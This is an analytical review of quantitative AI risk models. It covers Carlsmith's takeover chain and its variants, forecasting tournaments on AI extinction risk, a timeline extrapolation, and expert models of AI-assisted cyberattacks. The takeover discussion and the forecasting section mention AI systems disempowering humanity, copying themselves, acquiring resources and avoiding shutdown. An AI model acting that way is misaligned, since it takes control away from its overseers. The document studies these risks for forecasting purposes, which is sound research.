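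Bates tested a different structural assumption in a follow-up study. Carlsmith's chain of steps leaves out timing, so it cannot represent a solution to alignment that arrives just in time. Bates rebuilt it as a race between an AI catastrophe, a complete solution to alignment and an unrelated disaster such as a nuclear war. He held the probability of each step at its survey average and sampled only the dates. The estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

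This effect would not be visible from the medians alone. The median respondent expected catastrophe, if it came, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060, slightly too late to prevent it. But about 20% of respondents expected the solution first. The risk also depended on when AGI was invented, and roughly halved when that date was moved from 2024 to 2070, because researchers had longer to solve alignment.

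The new form was almost certain to lower the estimate, since every outcome Bates added was one in which the AI loses the race. Part of the drop went to other disasters, so the total risk of disaster fell by less than the AI estimate did. He also assumed that solving alignment is a single event that cuts the risk to zero.

Other changes would raise the estimate. Bates noted that the chain includes only one AGI, though people might have to contain several. If a second system independently had the same 57% chance of disempowering humanity, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 82%, and the survey's overall risk would rise from 18.7% to about 27%. Adding a clock and adding a second system are both reasonable, but they move the estimate in opposite directions by similar proportions.

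### An interactive version

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project turned Carlsmith's chain into a diagram of about 150 linked elements that runs in a web browser. Users can enter their own six probabilities or start from those of any reviewer. They can also change how uncertain each input is, how much weight each reviewer gets, and how much weight goes to arguments from outside the chain. These arguments include the poor record of past predictions of doom and the suggestion that a more intelligent "species" tends to displace a less intelligent one.

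The reviewers' median risk estimate was about 9%. Some reviewers gave no figure because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem, and no choice of weights can represent them properly.

The weight given to outside arguments could affect the estimate as much as a disputed premise. Suppose a user gets 9% from the chain and thinks the outside arguments support 1%. The weighted average is 7% if the chain counts three times as much as the outside arguments, and 5% if the two count equally. Participants at a workshop on the model recommended equal weights.

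The modellers also started from Carlsmith's own numbers and gradually widened the uncertainty in all six inputs. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean dropped only slightly, and only because the software held each input's median fixed instead of its mean. They concluded that the apparent fall in risk was an illusion for anyone asking how likely a catastrophe is. They did not publish a ranking of the six premises, so users have to find out which ones matter most to them.

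### Why forecasters disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute has approached the problem from the other side, by asking what would change people's minds. In its 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and specialists exchanged arguments before giving final answers. Their median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction were:

| By | Superforecasters | AI specialists | Ratio |
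|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The gap between the groups shrinks as the period gets longer, so part of the disagreement is about timing. The groups still disagreed after discussion, even though they agreed on many shorter-term predictions about AI. Estimates also varied enormously within each group. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate.

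The institute then brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, to look for questions that could settle the dispute. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Participants proposed questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and estimated how each answer would change their view. One of the best questions was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Based on the participants' estimates, learning the answer would on average close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly 1 percentage point out of 20.

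Arithmetic explains part of this disappointing result. A sceptic's current estimate is already an average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If a sceptic gives a question a 20% chance of a worrying answer, that answer can raise their estimate from 0.12% to at most 0.6% if their numbers are consistent. Large expected changes therefore have to come mostly from people who are already worried. A question with a low expected value could still persuade a sceptic, because an answer they consider very unlikely could move them a long way.

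The groups were much closer on a broader question, which covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI, and the worried group gave 40%. In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. This is evidence against the sceptics' timing, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the resulting systems would be.

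The wording of a question can affect estimates more than the respondents' expertise does. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very rare events, the median was 1 in 30 million. An analyst who uses such answers as inputs should treat the question format as an assumption to vary.

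Larger surveys have the same difficulty with definitions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if current practices continue. But the survey defined "catastrophic" as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than Carlsmith's. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to these definitions could move individual risks above or below 10%.

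A reader also cannot add the 18 risks together. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85% if the risks were independent, but it could be close to 21.5%, the figure for dangerous AI capabilities alone, if they overlapped completely. The survey asked directly for the probability of each outcome, without a model of how it would happen, so there are no inputs an analyst could vary to narrow this range.

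### Timeline models

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive can be insensitive to an input that looks important. One of the models behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, extrapolated the length of the tasks that AI can complete. On one of its growth curves, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the last. If the next doubling takes five months, the one after takes 4.5, and the total time for infinitely many doublings is

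5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

The curve therefore passes every task length within 50 months, whether AI can now manage tasks of an hour or a second. A critic pointed out in 2025 that even absurd changes to the starting length hardly moved the forecast. On an ordinary exponential curve, each halving of the starting length delays the result by five months. A one-at-a-time analysis of the first curve would correctly show that the starting length hardly matters. But this is because of the curve's assumed shape, which the analysis would hold fixed.

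### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cybercrime has a historical record, so models of it can start from data. Murray and colleagues first estimate the yearly damage from a type of attack without AI. They then ask how each input would change if attackers had an AI that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies this to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. In each model

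damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of several steps. Each simulation run uses a single expert's answers, so it doesn't mix different experts' views as Bates's method does.

They used two tools to find out which inputs mattered. The first, based on Shapley values, divides the increase in damage among the four factors. When factors are multiplied together, each one's share is the logarithm of its own increase divided by the logarithm of the total increase. If AI doubled the number of attackers and raised the chance of success by half, with nothing else changed, the number of attackers would account for 63% of the increase in damage and the chance of success for 37%. The factor with the largest share varied across the nine models, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

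The other tool, the δ index, measures how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty. All four contributed to a similar degree. One reason may be that each run uses one expert's set of answers, so learning one factor's value partly reveals which expert that is, and therefore gives some information about the other factors.

The results probably depended most on who supplied the estimates, which this analysis did not test. Nine human experts supplied estimates for only one of the nine models, on ransomware attacks against smaller companies. The other eight used estimates from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five cybersecurity specialists. Where the researchers could compare the two, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities in the formula were 70% too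 low, the actual damage would be about 37 times the estimate. In the ransomware model, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times that of the simulated experts.

The simulated experts also produced a strange result. In two of the nine models, giving attackers the best AI of late 2025 *reduced* the expected damage. The simulated experts did think that clumsy tools might get in skilled attackers' way, but the researchers also blame the ranges. The models calculate the mean of a quantity from its lowest value L, most likely value M and highest value H as

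(L + 4M + H) / 6

Suppose the damage per attack without AI has a most likely value of $1 million and a range of 0 to $20 million. The mean is $4 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to $1.5 million but gives a range of only $1 million to $3 million, the mean drops to $1.7 million. The model's damage estimate therefore falls even though the expert raised the most likely value.

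Some simplifications probably lower the estimates as well. Murray and colleagues ignore the likelihood that more criminals will try an attack once it becomes easier. They also assume that no attack can succeed by a route outside the model, and they say their method probably underestimates risks with very long tails. The companion report advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

These cyberattack models are nevertheless the only ones here with a proper global sensitivity analysis:

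| Model | Varied its uncertain inputs together? | Divided the output's uncertainty among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's chain | a few alternative scenarios | no |
| *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* | yes | no, only compared low-risk and high-risk runs |
| Bates's race against time | dates only | no |
| Interactive version of the chain | yes | no |
| Nine cyberattack models | yes | yes, among four factors |

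None of the models of AI takeover has a global sensitivity analysis. An analyst with the reviewers' answers could calculate Sobol indices in an afternoon, because a model that multiplies six probabilities takes almost no computing time to run. The analyst could then repeat the calculation with each reviewer's answers kept together as a set.

### Open problems

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, treats dependence between parameters as a central concern. It notes that most current models assume parameters are independent and that this is rarely justified, since an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Estimating the link between every pair of parameters would add disputed numbers, so the paper favours models with fewer parameters. For takeover models, an alternative that needs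 no new estimates is to keep each expert's answers together.

The workshop also favoured using several models with different structures. Two models may disagree about the amount of damage but agree on which of two safeguards prevents more of it, and that is often enough to make a decision. The paper suggests averaging models as weather forecasters do, with more weight on those that have predicted well. This works for weather forecasts, but models of AI catastrophe have no record of predictions from which to set the weights, as the paper's discussion of validation makes clear.

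Without such a record, Jackson and colleagues propose checking whether a model ranks its inputs in the same order when different people supply the estimates. If the order changes, a funder has reason not to pay for research on an input just because it ranked first in one version, though a stable order would not prove the model right. The cyberattack researchers could run this test now on their ransomware model, for which they already have both human and simulated estimates.
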